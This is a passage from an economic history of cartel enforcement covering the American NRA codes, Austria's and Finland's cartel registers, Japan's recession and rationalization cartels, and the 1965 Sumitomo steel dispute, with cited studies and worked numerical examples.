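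Cost differences and falling expectations of sanctions are compatible explanations for the collapse. In the invented example, a firm with a compliance cost of 10 will comply only if it expects sanctions of at least 40. A firm with a compliance cost of 30, perhaps because it had paid much lower wages before, must expect at least 60. Expected sanctions of 42 would therefore keep the first firm complying but not the second. But cost differences alone do not explain why so many firms obeyed in the autumn of 1933 and cheated the following spring, because those differences already existed when the codes began.

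Some codes were also easier to enforce than others. Matthew Krepps (1997) found that industries whose codes required open price filing were much better at raising the margin between prices and costs. Taylor (2007) found that output fell more in industries whose codes set production quotas, restricted new capacity or required firms to file data regularly.

Taylor repeated this test in the later book with fewer overlapping industries, 38 in all, and with seasonally adjusted figures. Of the three rules, only regular data filing still had a reasonably clear effect. It was associated with monthly output growth about 1.2 percentage points lower, though a difference that large would occur about 8 percent of the time if the rule had no effect. This effect disappeared when Taylor accounted for whether the industry had a trade association. Industries with an association had monthly output growth almost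 3 percentage points lower during their codes than industries without one.

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether reporting helps a cartel. It suggests that requiring firms to file figures achieves little unless an organisation reads them and acts on them. But industries with strong associations may have been better at colluding from the start and simply written reporting duties into their codes.

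Code length also mattered. Some codes had only a few pages, with little beyond the compulsory wage and hour rules, while others had dozens of pages on prices, output and capacity. In the industries with the 18 longest codes, output fell by about 11 percent over the life of the average code, compared with what Taylor's model would otherwise predict. The 20 shortest codes had no significant effect on output. Prices under long codes rose by 4 to 5 percent in each of the first three months after the month of adoption, after which the increases quickly shrank.

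Studies of individual plants also suggest that some collusion took place. *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) develops a test for the cement industry and applies it to plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Taylor counts the result among the evidence that firms colluded.

The evidence from the macaroni industry is mixed. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, found that the margin between prices and costs did not change after the act. But prices responded less to changes in costs, differed less from plant to plant, and stayed the same for longer, as they would if producers were coordinating. Hoskins may therefore have exaggerated the collapse, or producers may have coordinated for a while without earning much from it. Census figures collected every two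 years cannot show whether coordination broke down in the spring of 1934.

Some industries could probably have kept their agreements without help from the Compliance Division. Taylor and Klein point out that the codes still shielded firms from antitrust law after the crisis. That protection may have been enough in industries with few firms or a strong trade association.

### The Schechter decision

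The Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn, were convicted of violating the live poultry code and appealed. On 27 May 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned their convictions, which ended the codes. The Court held that Congress had given the president the power to make law without adequately limiting how he used it, and that the Schechters' local sales were outside the federal government's power to regulate interstate commerce.

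The ruling ended the codes as law, and the government dropped its pending cases. The codes might not have lasted much longer anyway, because the act was due to expire in June. Time's *Recovery* (1935) reported that a month before the ruling, Johnson had testified to a Senate committee on a bill to renew the NRA.

According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the agency itself was not abolished until 1 January 1936, and the committee that completed its studies made its final report in February 1937. Every code had included the right to bargain collectively, which Congress restored in the National Labor Relations Act of July 1935.

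The Supreme Court objected to the regulation of local business and to the president's nearly unlimited power to approve codes. It did not rule that Congress could never exempt cartels from antitrust law. Firms that fixed prices at home were again subject to the Sherman Act, but export associations kept their 1918 exemption.

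## Registered cartels in Austria and Finland

From 1951, Austrian firms could register a cartel contract with a court and enforce it like other contracts, whereas firms that kept to the American codes could not sue a competitor that broke them. Finland began registering cartels in 1959, but firms there could not count on the courts to enforce their contracts. Both registers kept copies of the contracts, unlike the yearly statements of American export associations, which contained no quotas. Economists have since counted the clauses in the archived contracts, so it is possible to compare the checks that firms wanted with and without reliable court enforcement.

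### The Austrian register

Austria passed its first cartel law over the objections of some Soviet and American members of the Allied Council, which oversaw the occupied country. *Registered cartels in Austria* (Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Austrians generally thought cartels stabilised the economy. Under the 1972 version of the law, firms had to register any binding agreement to limit competition, unless their market share was below 5 percent nationally and 25 percent locally. They had to register informal understandings only if the chairman of the cartel court told them to, which happened once.

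The firms gave the court their contract and an economic justification for it. A professional judge decided the case with two lay judges, one appointed by the Chamber of Labor and one by the Chamber of Commerce. Every employee and firm in the country had to belong to one of these chambers. The chambers and the government's lawyers were parties to each case and could ask for a review. The Chamber of Labor did so for 42 of the 80 contracts in the study. The firms had to change 29 contracts, often by shortening the term or reducing the payments between members.

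The court never rejected a cartel for lack of an economic justification. Fink and colleagues explain that the Chamber of Labor often accepted cartels as part of a larger compromise between labor and business. However, the court prohibited contracts it considered immoral, such as a 1975 agreement among firms that were supposed to be bidding against each other.

The chambers also controlled many prices. Firms could ask a joint committee for an increase once a year, and the committee normally approved it if costs had risen. It had no procedure for lowering prices. The cement makers got increases when energy became expensive in 1973 and 1979, and their profit margin grew when energy became cheaper in the 1980s. A cartel contract in such an industry mainly kept members from selling below the permitted maximum.

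Operating an unregistered cartel was a crime, but official statistics show only two convictions in the period. A better reason to register was that members could then sue each other. The law let judges reduce the fines in a contract, and barred cartels from penalising a member for leaving or demanding more than six months' notice. From 1988 the court approved contracts for at most five years at a time. After Austria joined the European Union in 1995, cartels that might affect trade had to comply with European competition law, and the register closed at the end of 2006.

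### What Austrian firms wrote into their contracts

The archive has about 125 folders with 149 agreements. Fink and colleagues combined renewals and amendments with the original contracts and excluded agreements between suppliers and their customers. This left 80 contracts among competitors, all registered in or after 1973, when existing cartels had to register again. They recorded which of 109 possible clauses each contract contained, and the average contract had 25. The longest contract, for sugar, was 105 pages. One of the smallest cartels was between a village grocery and a restaurant, which agreed not to compete with each other.

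Thirty-seven contracts set quotas and 41 set prices. Another 26 divided up products, customers, suppliers or territories, which the study calls specialisation. Payment terms were the most common subject, appearing in 44 contracts. A seller can charge the full cartel price and still give a secret discount, for example by letting a favoured customer pay three months late. To prevent this, 27 of the 41 price contracts also fixed payment terms. Eighteen contracts made members liable for their sales agents, so that a firm could not cut prices through an agent.

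More than half of the contracts combined several methods, so the checks that went with each method are easiest to see in the contracts that used only one.

| Clause | Quotas only (10) | Specialisation only (7) | Prices only (7) | Payment terms only (13) | All contracts (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 46 |
| Reports on request | 9 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 61 |
| Independent auditor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 28 |
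| Compensation between members | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Fines | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 51 |
| Exclusion from the cartel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| Arbitration panel | 10 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 64 |

Quota cartels relied on regular reports and compensation. A firm can exceed its quota unintentionally, because it does not fully control how much its customers order, and the excess is easy to measure in tons. Secret discounts are usually deliberate, and the harm to each rival is hard to calculate. Cartels that regulated payment terms therefore fined members and asked for records when they suspected a violation. Cartels that divided up products needed the fewest checks, presumably because competitors soon notice when a firm starts selling the wrong product.

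Members did not usually see each other's records. In 57 of the 61 contracts that required reports on request, one of the cartel's own bodies, such as a committee or its lawyer, made the request. In the other four, which each had six members or fewer, the information went to all members. Only the cement contract required members to report their costs, perhaps because firms already had to disclose them when they asked for a price increase.

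The fines were small. The largest fine any contract allowed was about €75,000 in 2014 money, and the median maximum in contracts that dealt only with prices was slightly over €5,000. Fink and colleagues doubt that such sums did much to enforce the agreements. The contracts do not record how often cartels fined their members. To make sure members would pay, 16 cartels asked them for a deposit, usually a bill of exchange (a signed payment document). In nine of these cartels the bill was blank, so there was no upper limit on what the cartel could claim.

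### From quota to penalty

A hypothetical example can show how such clauses worked together. Four wire makers each have a quota of 25,000 tons a year and earn €40 on every ton. One, Alpha, sells 28,000 tons, while the other three sell 24,000 each. All four send monthly sales reports to the cartel's office.

At the end of the year, the office sees that Alpha is 3,000 tons over its quota. The contract sets compensation at €50 a ton, so Alpha pays €150,000, which the other members split equally. Alpha earned only €120,000 on the extra tons, so it is €30,000 worse off than if it had kept to its quota. If the rate had been €30 a ton, Alpha would have kept €30,000 and had a reason to exceed its quota again.

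Alpha could instead report sales of only 25,000 tons. Its competitors, each 1,000 tons short, become suspicious and ask for an investigation. An independent auditor finds the unreported sales in Alpha's books. Alpha now owes the €150,000 and a fine for breaking the agreement. It can appeal to the arbitration panel. If it loses and still refuses to pay, the cartel can sue or cash the bill of exchange Alpha deposited.

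With a fine of €5,000, Alpha gains €120,000 from the extra sales but loses €155,000 if the auditor catches it. Hiding the sales is therefore profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 120/155, or about 77 percent. Even with a fine of €75,000, it is profitable below 53 percent. The cartel would do better to improve its audits than to raise the fine by a few thousand euros. But only 15 of the 37 Austrian contracts with quotas provided for an independent auditor, and only four included a fine for false information.

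This calculation leaves out what Alpha might lose later. Fifteen of the quota contracts allowed the other members to leave immediately if one left, so a serious quarrel could end the whole agreement.

### The Finnish register

Finland's first cartel law, in force from 1958, was meant to collect information about cartels, and it banned only certain bidding rings. At first a cartel had to register only if officials contacted its members, who then had to answer. By 1962 officials had sent 9,539 inquiries and registered 310 cartels. From 1964 a cartel with a formal organisation, such as an association, had to register without being asked or risk a small fine.

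The government published basic information about each registered cartel in its official journal, so customers could find out that the cartel existed. The register's folders held a short description, the correspondence and, if the firms had sent it, the contract. Two heads of the Finnish competition authority later wrote that registration had become "a sign of acceptability", at least for the members.

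Registration probably did not help Finnish cartels much in court. For *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) interviewed people who had worked with the register. The interviewees could recall only one lawsuit over a cartel contract, in the early 1980s, in which the court awarded damages. The case helped bring about a 1988 law that voided the penalties in cartel contracts, and cartels became illegal in 1993. Some cartels had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, but the proceedings were confidential, so nobody knows how often they did.

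### What Finnish firms agreed on

Hyytinen and colleagues classified all 898 cartels registered between 1959 and 1990 by their main method. They counted agreements on payment terms as price agreements.

| Main method | Manufacturing (364) | Other industries (534) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 23% | 62% |
| Dividing markets only | 53% | 9% |
| Quotas | 16% | 3% |
| Prices and dividing markets | 4% | 15% |

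The rest had none of these clauses. Most of the manufacturers that divided markets did so by product, and many of these cartels had only two members. In one, a maker of plywood boxes stopped production and promised not to return for 15 years. The remaining firm paid it a royalty on sales and assured officials at the register that this did not create a monopoly.

After allowing for other differences between industries, cartels that sold mainly to consumers were 16 percentage points more likely to agree only on prices than cartels that sold to businesses, and 9 points less likely to use quotas. This fits Stigler's theory, because competitors can see shop prices but not the prices industrial customers negotiate. Shops also cannot easily control how many consumers choose them, so quotas are hard to keep.

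The economists then read the files of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels more closely. They chose the first cartels to register in each industry, because firms could write more freely in the early years. Of the 19 quota cartels in this group, 63 percent had rules for monitoring members and 47 percent had fines. Of the 45 cartels that agreed only on prices, 20 percent had monitoring rules and 9 percent had fines, though about half could expel a member.

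The plywood cartel required reports on sales, deliveries and production twice a month, and a certified auditor had to confirm them twice a year. In the glass cartel, a committee could order a member to cut production or close a plant for a time, but the member had to receive compensation.

### Private penalties with and without courts

Fines appear in 64 percent of the Austrian contracts but only 15 percent of the 108 Finnish ones. If courts could replace private penalties, the Austrian share should have been lower. Part of the gap exists because quotas were more common in Austria. Among quota cartels, the shares are 62 percent in Austria and 47 percent in Finland. But 15 of the 20 Austrian cartels that dealt only with prices or only with payment terms had fines, compared with 9 percent of the similar Finnish group.

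One explanation is that a fine is more effective when a court will enforce it. Fink and colleagues add that private penalties spared Austrian firms the time and expense of a lawsuit. A member that knew it would lose in court had good reason to accept the arbitration panel's decision.

A more mundane explanation is that Austrian lawyers copied their clauses. A small group of law offices handled cartel matters in Austria, and the Austrian researchers told Hyytinen and colleagues that registrations went through law firms and followed a standard form. Finnish contracts had no common pattern. Some Austrian clauses may therefore reflect a lawyer's habits more than the cartel members' concerns. Copying cannot explain everything, though, because the Austrian clauses differ so much between quota cartels and other cartels.

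*Legal and Illegal Cartels in the European Cement Industry* (Fink and Frübing, 2015) compares cement cartels in Austria, Germany, Poland and Norway. Legal and illegal cartels monitored their members and exchanged information in similar ways but responded differently to cheating, which suggests that legality affects how cartels punish members more than how they monitor them.

### How long cartels lasted, and what the registers missed

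The median Austrian contract stayed on the register for 15.5 years, counting only from 1976. For contracts that used only quotas, the median was 5.8 years, possibly because the chambers distrusted quotas and insisted on shorter terms. These figures don't measure compliance, since members could have cheated for years under a contract that was still on file.

The Finnish register had a similar problem. Cartels could register when they formed and deregister when they ended, but officials did not always know whether a cartel was active in between, as Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen point out in *Cartels Uncovered* (2018). They therefore use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that in any year an industry either has a cartel or does not, even when the register does not show which. The model uses the years with information to estimate how likely an industry is to form a cartel and how likely an existing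 cartel is to end.

They applied the model to Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990 and found that cartels, once formed, tended to last. By the end of the period, almost all the industries had one. Durability matters a great deal here. Suppose that 20 percent of the industries without a cartel form one each year. If 10 percent of existing cartels end each year, the share of industries with a cartel settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.10), or 67 percent. If only 1 percent end, it settles at 95 percent. (These rates are invented.)

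The Finnish economists also found that industries more likely to have a cartel had higher margins between prices and costs. This is indirect evidence that members complied at least partly, since widespread cheating would have pushed prices down. However, firms may have found it easier to form cartels in industries that were already profitable.

In Austria, registered cartels included only a small share of firms, and many industries had none. The other firms did not necessarily compete, since they could coordinate price increases through the chambers' committee, and a legal commentator cited by Fink and colleagues thought that cartels often operated informally. Firms that stayed off the register gave up the right to sue each other. They may have been few enough, or known each other well enough, to do without auditors and deposits, in which case a typical cartel needed fewer formal checks than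 the registered contracts suggest.

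## Japan's authorised recession and rationalization cartels

Japan prohibited nearly all cartels in 1947, unlike Austria and Finland, where firms could form most cartels as long as they registered them. But Japan then allowed so many exceptions that 1,079 authorised cartels existed by 1966. Ohata and Kurosawa, in *Policy transfer and its limits*, call Japan's cartel registration system the most encompassing in the world at the time.

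### From the ban of 1947 to the exceptions of 1953

Before World War II, Japanese firms could make cartel agreements freely. A 1931 law required large cartels in selected industries to report to the government. If more than two thirds of an industry's firms belonged to the cartel, the government could order outsiders to obey the cartel's rules. During the war, the government used the old cartels to ration goods and materials. *Competition in Japan* (Porter and Sakakibara, 2004) counts 1,538 wartime "control organizations".

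The American occupation authorities saw the zaibatsu, large and mostly family-owned business groups, as a source of Japanese militarism. They ordered the Japanese government to draft a competition law that would keep these groups from coming back. Japanese officials thought such a law would be harmful and useless, and the Americans rejected each of their bills until the officials wrote one to American instructions. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in March 1947 with little debate.

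The Antimonopoly Act was stricter than American antitrust law. Competitors could not agree on prices, output, customers, technology or new plants unless the effect was negligible. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), which enforces the act, could order a company much stronger than its rivals to transfer part of its business to another firm merely because of that strength, but the JFTC never used this power. Ariga and Rieke (1964), in *The Antimonopoly Law of Japan and Its Enforcement*, report that some Japanese suspected the victors of the Second World War of wanting to keep the country weak.

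The first authorised cartel after the war had no basis in the act. In February 1952, as the price of cotton yarn was falling, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) recommended that the major spinning mills together make no more than 150,000 bales a month, and suggested a maximum for each mill. It warned that mills that ignored the recommendation would receive less imported raw cotton. Yoshikawa (1983), in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, writes that all the mills complied and the price soon stabilised.

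The occupation ended two months later. In 1953 the Diet repealed the flat ban on cartels and the power to split up strong companies, and added exceptions for recession cartels and rationalization cartels. According to *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan* (Iyori, 1973), these exceptions followed a West German bill of 1951. Other cartels were illegal only if they substantially restrained competition and harmed the public interest.

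Supporters of the change argued that Japanese companies could not easily cut production in a slump. They had borrowed heavily and rarely dismissed workers, so most of their costs stayed the same however little they produced. Suppose a mill's average cost is 100 yen a kilo, of which 60 yen goes on interest and wages it must pay anyway. If the price falls to 80 yen, the mill loses money overall, but each kilo it sells still brings in 40 yen more than it would save by not making it. So the mill and its competitors keep producing, and the price stays low.

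### What the firms had to prove

Producers who wanted a recession cartel had to show that

- the price of their product had fallen below the average cost of production,
- most of the producers were in danger of having to close, and
- they could not overcome the danger by cutting their costs.

Firms in an authorised recession cartel could agree to limit production, sales or the use of their equipment. They could fix prices only if these limits had failed or were impractical. The cartel could not go further than the emergency required, unduly harm consumers or related businesses, or discriminate unfairly. Membership had to be open and voluntary.

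The test limited the harm to customers, but it also selected industries whose firms were close to bankruptcy and so had the most reason to cheat.

A rationalization cartel was supposed to reduce costs or improve quality. Firms could agree on technology, share transport and storage, or buy scrap and by-products together. They did not have to show that prices had fallen below cost or that most of them were in danger, but the limits on recession cartels, such as the ban on unduly harming consumers, applied here too. If the members divided up production, they also could not concentrate too much of it in one firm. Steelmakers with blast furnaces used this exception to agree on how much scrap to buy and at what price. Their cartel began in 1955 with eight members and was still in force in September 1972, after 13 renewals. It may have made steel cheaper to produce, but scrap dealers faced buyers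 who did not compete with one another.

### Approval and renewal

The firms filed a draft of their agreement with the JFTC, which examined it and had to consult the minister responsible for the industry before approving it. An approval usually lasted only four or six months (Matsushita 1996, *The Intersection of Industrial Policy and Competition*). The JFTC announced its decisions in the official gazette or elsewhere, often with the names of the companies, the products, the restrictions and the reasons. Outsiders and others affected could file a complaint, and the JFTC then held a public hearing.

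A cartel had to obtain a renewal to continue. Iyori lists 39 recession cartels approved by January 1973, 25 of which had been renewed at least once. Most ended within about a year, but one for flax and ramie yarn lasted five and a half years. Only four of the 39 fixed prices. The others, including a cartel of eight mashed potato flake producers, limited quantities or the use of equipment.

The legal conditions protected customers, other businesses and the members themselves, but did not require anyone to check whether members kept to their quotas. In 1964 the JFTC had 266 employees, including typists, for all its work under the Antimonopoly Act.

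### The cartels that ministries approved

Most authorised cartels did not have to pass these tests. From 1952 the Diet passed special laws, which Yoshikawa calls "bypass statutes", for small firms, foreign trade and particular industries. At the peak there were more than 30 of these laws. Under most of them, firms applied to the ministry in charge of their industry, and many of the laws let them form a cartel to prevent "excessive competition" even if prices were still above cost. Exporters could form some cartels just by notifying MITI.

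The JFTC still had some influence. Ohata and Kurosawa cite a 1977 count in which two thirds of the special laws required its consent. Under others, a ministry only had to consult or notify it, and by 1964 this was true of export cartels, one of the largest groups.

| Authorised cartels | March 1963 | March 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium firms, under their main law | 591 | 604 |
| Exports and imports | 194 | 177 |
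| Recession cartels | 1 | 9 |
| All others | 216 | 186 |
| Total | 1,002 | 976 |

The 1963 figures come from Ariga and Rieke, and the 1972 figures come from Iyori, who also lists the nine recession cartels for that year. There were almost no authorised cartels in March 1952. The number peaked in 1966 and then fell slightly, as critics blamed the cartels for rising consumer prices.

Many of the small-firm cartels lasted for years. Of the 604 in 1972, 334 had existed for more than five years. All 123 cartels under a separate law for barbers, laundries, beauty parlors and similar businesses had also existed that long.

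Yoshikawa reports 19,762 cartels under the special laws between 1953 and March 1982, compared with 265 under the Antimonopoly Act. These totals probably count each cartel once for every year it existed, since Iyori lists only 39 recession cartels in the first twenty years. Even so, they suggest that the Act's stricter tests applied to little more than one in a hundred authorised cartels.

The number of cartels is a poor measure of how much of the economy they covered, because an agreement among village barbers counts the same as one among steelmakers. The JFTC tried to measure coverage for March 1963 by matching the authorised cartels, together with 27 production cuts that ministries had recommended, to 1,748 manufactured products. Cartels covered 19 percent of the products but 28 percent of the value of shipments, and 78 percent in textiles. Excluding agreements that applied only to exports,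 the share of all shipments was just under 20 percent.

The JFTC also found that these agreements, excluding those for export goods, contained 158 limits on equipment, 119 on quantities and only 10 on prices. Firms may have preferred to limit equipment and quantities because extra machines or shipments are easier to detect than secret discounts. Officials were also more willing to approve these limits than limits on prices.

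Recommended production cuts like the one in cotton were a form of administrative guidance, a ministry's legally non-binding request to firms. Iyori's figures show that such recommendations became rare in the mid-1960s.

| Year | Recession cartels | Recommended cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | 33 |
| 1962 | 2 | 12 |
| 1965 | 18 | 1 |
| 1972 | 13 | 0 |

MITI's recommendations had depended on its control of foreign currency, which importers needed to buy raw materials. Japan gave up much of this control as it opened its markets in the early 1960s. In 1964 MITI agreed with the JFTC that industries would normally apply for recession cartels instead, though a dispute over a recommended cut soon followed in the steel industry. The jump to 18 recession cartels in 1965 therefore partly reflected a change of legal form and does not show that the JFTC had relaxed its standards.

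### Idle spindles in the cotton industry

Cotton mills' own records show that in the 1950s MITI tried to make firms comply by controlling their supply of imported cotton, which limited how much yarn each mill could produce. A mill that received enough cotton for 1,000 bales of yarn could not secretly make 1,200 for long, so officials did not need to inspect it.

From 1956 a special law also required every firm to register its spinning equipment with the government and to use only registered equipment. Kiyota and Okazaki (2008) found in *Industrial Policy Cuts Two Ways* that the number of registered spindles did not increase after 1957. In April 1959 the government decided that 1.28 million spindles were surplus and told the mills to stop using them. Each firm had to idle 7.5 percent of its first 7,000 spindles and 15 percent of the rest, so a firm with 100,000 spindles had to idle 14,475.

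The mills knew that MITI would soon lose its control over raw cotton. In 1959 their trade association asked for a new "industrial order" to replace it, and the Diet amended the law in July 1960. The government could now order firms to idle equipment for short periods, and firms that disobeyed were fined. Controls on raw cotton imports ended in April 1961. That October, the government lowered the two rates to 6 and 12 percent.

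Firms reported to the trade association how many spindles they had idled. On average, they reported idling between 6.8 and 8.6 percent of their spindles from 1959 to 1964, which is consistent with the rules. Some firms reported shares outside the legal range, but Kiyota and Okazaki could not tell whether these firms had broken the law or filled in the form incorrectly. A mill secretly running spindles it was supposed to idle would presumably have reported them as idle, so actual compliance may have been lower than the reports suggest.

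Even when spindles are counted accurately, a mill can raise output by running the remaining ones for more hours or replacing slow workers. Mills could not do this under the earlier limits on raw cotton.

In October 1964 a new law ended the short-term orders, and mills that wanted a temporary cut had to ask the JFTC for a recession cartel. A year later, 163 companies obtained one for cotton and spun rayon yarn. It lasted 15 months.

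### Outsiders

The equipment rules applied to every cotton mill, whereas a recession cartel could bind only firms that agreed to join. The law also prohibited recession and rationalization cartels from trying to drive non-members out of business. Members could do little if a non-member expanded while they cut production.

This mattered less in industries with few producers. At least 25 of the 39 recession cartels had twelve members or fewer, and those for tires and stainless steel had six. In such industries, nearly every producer could take part in the talks, and a firm that stayed out or exceeded its quota would have been easy to notice.

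Small firms had more trouble with outsiders, the firms that had not joined a cartel, and the special laws gave them more help. About half of these laws let the government regulate outsiders. Under the main law for small firms, it could order outsiders to obey the cartel's limits, and those that refused risked a fine or an order to stop operating. The government could also force outsiders to join and forbid members to leave, but by 1964 it had never forced anyone to join. Some lawyers doubted that the constitution allowed such compulsion.

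### Prices, productivity and capacity

It is hard to tell whether recession cartels raised prices, because an industry could get one only when its price was unusually low. Suppose the price of a product normally moves between 90 and 110, and the JFTC approves a cartel when it is at 90. If the price is at 100 a year later, it has risen by 11 percent, but it might have risen that much without a cartel. The cotton mills' success in 1952 is weak evidence for the same reason. A fair test would compare the industry with others that had equally low prices and no cartel.

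Economy-wide profits give little sign that Japanese firms escaped competition. Porter and Sakakibara cite a study of 1985–1989 in which American firms earned 6.3 percent a year on their assets and Japanese firms 4.3 percent, after adjusting for differences in taxes, accounting and debt. In 1963 the four largest firms in an average manufacturing industry had 35 percent of the market in Japan and 41 percent in the United States. But these averages cover all industries, so they could hide large effects in those with cartels.

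Kiyota and Okazaki measured the effects on the cotton industry more directly. They followed more than 120 firms a year from 1956 to 1964 and estimated each firm's total factor productivity, or how much it produced from a given amount of labor, equipment, materials and energy. The ten largest firms kept about 48 percent of the market from 1957 to 1964. Yet they were less productive on average than the small firms, and after 1959 their productivity fell by 0.7 percent a year.

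In open competition, the more productive small firms would probably have taken customers from the large ones. The equipment rules made this difficult, because a small firm could not register new spindles even if it had plenty of orders. Kiyota and Okazaki conclude that the government succeeded in controlling the mills' output and that productivity suffered as a result. The industry's productivity had been growing before 1959 and fell afterward.

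They also tested whether firms that had to idle a larger share of their spindles became less productive. A simple comparison showed no significant effect. Larger firms had to idle a larger share, so a second estimate used each firm's equipment to predict its idle share. This estimate was negative and significant. The method assumes that size affected productivity only through the idling rules, which is doubtful. Large firms may have stagnated for other reasons, and their productivity had already stopped growing between 1956 and 1959. The evidence that the rules froze market shares is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced productivity.

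Porter and Sakakibara argue that, across the economy, the industries in which Japan restricted competition did poorly abroad, while successful exporters competed fiercely at home. This counts against the idea that cartels made Japan rich, but it does not prove that they made industries weak, because the government often allowed cartels in industries that were already in trouble.

The best argument for the cartels is that they helped industries that had to shrink. A company that closes a plant on its own loses customers to competitors that keep theirs open, so each waits for the others. A special law of the 1980s allowed MITI to direct an industry to reduce its capacity, and the companies then agreed on how much each would scrap. The government guaranteed loans to companies that took part. Matsushita credits these measures with some success in aluminium, petrochemicals, steel and wood pulp,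 but does not compare these industries with others that shrank without the measures.

Ohata and Kurosawa are more critical, writing that authorised cartels tended to keep firms from leaving the market, contrary to the policy's purpose. Higher prices help the weakest producers survive, and their plants add to excess capacity in the next slump. Of the 13 recession cartels that Iyori lists for 1972, six were for products that had already had one, including stainless steel, liner board and graphite electrodes. This pattern would be expected if cartels preserved surplus capacity. But demand for such products also rises and falls sharply with the business cycle, so the same industries might have been in trouble in both slumps even without cartels.

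Cartels can also encourage firms to build too much capacity. Suppose every firm must idle 15 percent of its machines. A firm with 100 machines can run 85, but a firm that has expanded to 120 can run 102. If firms expect such cuts in future slumps, they have a reason to add machines now. The cotton law prevented this by refusing new registrations, which also kept efficient small firms from growing. Ohata and Kurosawa say much of the expansion in the 1950s and 1960s happened simply because nearly everyone expected demand to keep rising.

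Matsushita reports another criticism, that companies which had planned a legal cartel together got used to colluding and continued in other areas after the cartel ended. The JFTC's time limits could end an approval, but the managers still knew one another and had learned how to reach an agreement.

### The end of the exemptions

From the 1980s, the United States and Europe criticised Japan's lenient treatment of cartels, and many Japanese had also lost patience with the power of the ministries. The JFTC had never liked the exemptions and now had more support. The last rationalization cartel dated from 1982 and the last recession cartel from 1989. When Matsushita wrote in 1996, Japan had been in a serious slump for six years, and the JFTC had allowed no recession cartels during it.

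In July 1997 the Diet abolished or amended about 20 of the special laws. In July 1999 it repealed the provisions for recession and rationalization cartels, which had been out of use for ten years or more. A few authorised cartels remained, mostly in insurance, shipping and road transport. Ohata and Kurosawa note that the United States and Europe had similar exemptions in these industries.

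## Japan's steel cutback of 1965 and the refusal of Sumitomo Metals

In 1965, Japan's largest steelmakers cut their output on MITI's recommendation instead of applying to the JFTC for a recession cartel. One of them, Sumitomo Metal Industries, rejected its quota in November, and MITI threatened to restrict the company's coking coal imports. Historians have often used the dispute to explain how Japanese ministries could control companies without legal penalties, but they disagree about who won.

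### Six steelmakers and their market shares

MITI had previously supervised the major manufacturers' steel sales under the "open sale" system, which Yoshikawa lists among the cartels formed through guidance. According to Miwa and Ramseyer's *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (2002), the six largest producers had also met regularly for several years to discuss their plans for new capacity. The newer companies told the older ones that market shares were bound to change. Zhang notes in *1950年代住友金属工業の銑鋼一貫企業化過程* (1992) that the six voluntarily adjusted some of their investment, but not as much as the older companies had expected.

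Sumitomo was one of the newer companies. It had long made most of its steel from scrap, and in the 1950s it decided to produce its own iron. It took over a smaller company with a blast furnace in 1953, borrowed $33 million from the World Bank in 1958, and lit the first furnace at its Wakayama works in 1961. *戦後鉄鋼業の発展と企業家活動* (Hamada 2014) gives each company's share of Japan's crude steel output.

| Company | 1960 | 1965 |
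|---|---|---|
| Yawata | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| Fuji | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Nippon Kokan | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| Kawasaki | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| Sumitomo | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Kobe | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Any quota based on the past would therefore cost Sumitomo more than its rivals.

### The slump and the quotas

Japan's iron and steel output grew by 24 percent in 1964 but by only 3 percent in 1965, according to the index in Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). The steelmakers had probably caused part of the problem themselves. Large steel plants took years to build, and companies could not easily adjust their supply when demand changed (Kim 2011, *高度成長期における鉄鋼取引*).

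In early 1965 the companies discussed a joint production cut. On 26 May a committee of their trade association, the Iron and Steel Federation, decided that the companies had to reduce production to keep prices up. About a month later, MITI asked the federation to organise the cut. On 12 July the presidents of the six companies adopted quotas for July to September. Each company could produce at up to 90 percent of its rate from October 1964 to March 1965, when there had been no limits.

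A private agreement to cut output could have led to criminal charges under the Antimonopoly Act, and the companies could not have enforced it. A recession cartel would have been legal, but it would not have bound its members either. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, the companies therefore hoped that MITI's endorsement would protect them from prosecution and hold them to their quotas. Miwa and Ramseyer argue that MITI was enforcing a private cartel and had no industrial plan of its own at stake.

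### Why Sumitomo thought the base unfair

Sumitomo lit its third Wakayama furnace in April 1965, just after the base period ended. The furnace could make 3,300 tons of iron a day, more than the first two combined, but none of its output counted in setting the quota. Kawasaki had a similar grievance because it had lit a larger furnace in March, the last month of the base period. But it was still among the five companies that wanted Sumitomo to comply.

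Exports were the other main issue. Sumitomo sold more abroad than the other producers and wanted quotas that covered only the home market. It supported a domestic cartel in principle and accepted the July quotas as an emergency measure while it kept negotiating.

Sumitomo's president, Hosai Hyuga, also accused Yawata and Fuji of selfishly obtaining extra quota in the name of Tokai Steel, a new company that Fuji had founded with businesses in the Nagoya region. Hyuga argued that market shares should change with each company's efforts. Fuji's president, Shigeo Nagano, took the hardest line against Sumitomo, according to Hamada.

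### How quotas can penalise growth and reward building

Quotas based on past output were harder on growing companies. Suppose two steelmakers each produced 100,000 tons a month in the base period, their full capacity, and each receives a quota of 90,000. One then opens a modern furnace that raises its capacity to 140,000. The other company has to idle a tenth of its capacity, while the growing one has to idle more than a third.

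The quotas also raise the cost of making steel. If the growing company spends 5,000 yen less per ton than the older one, the cheapest split is 140,000 tons for the growing company and 40,000 for the older one. This would move 50,000 tons to the cheaper producer and save 250 million yen a month, but the quotas do not allow it.

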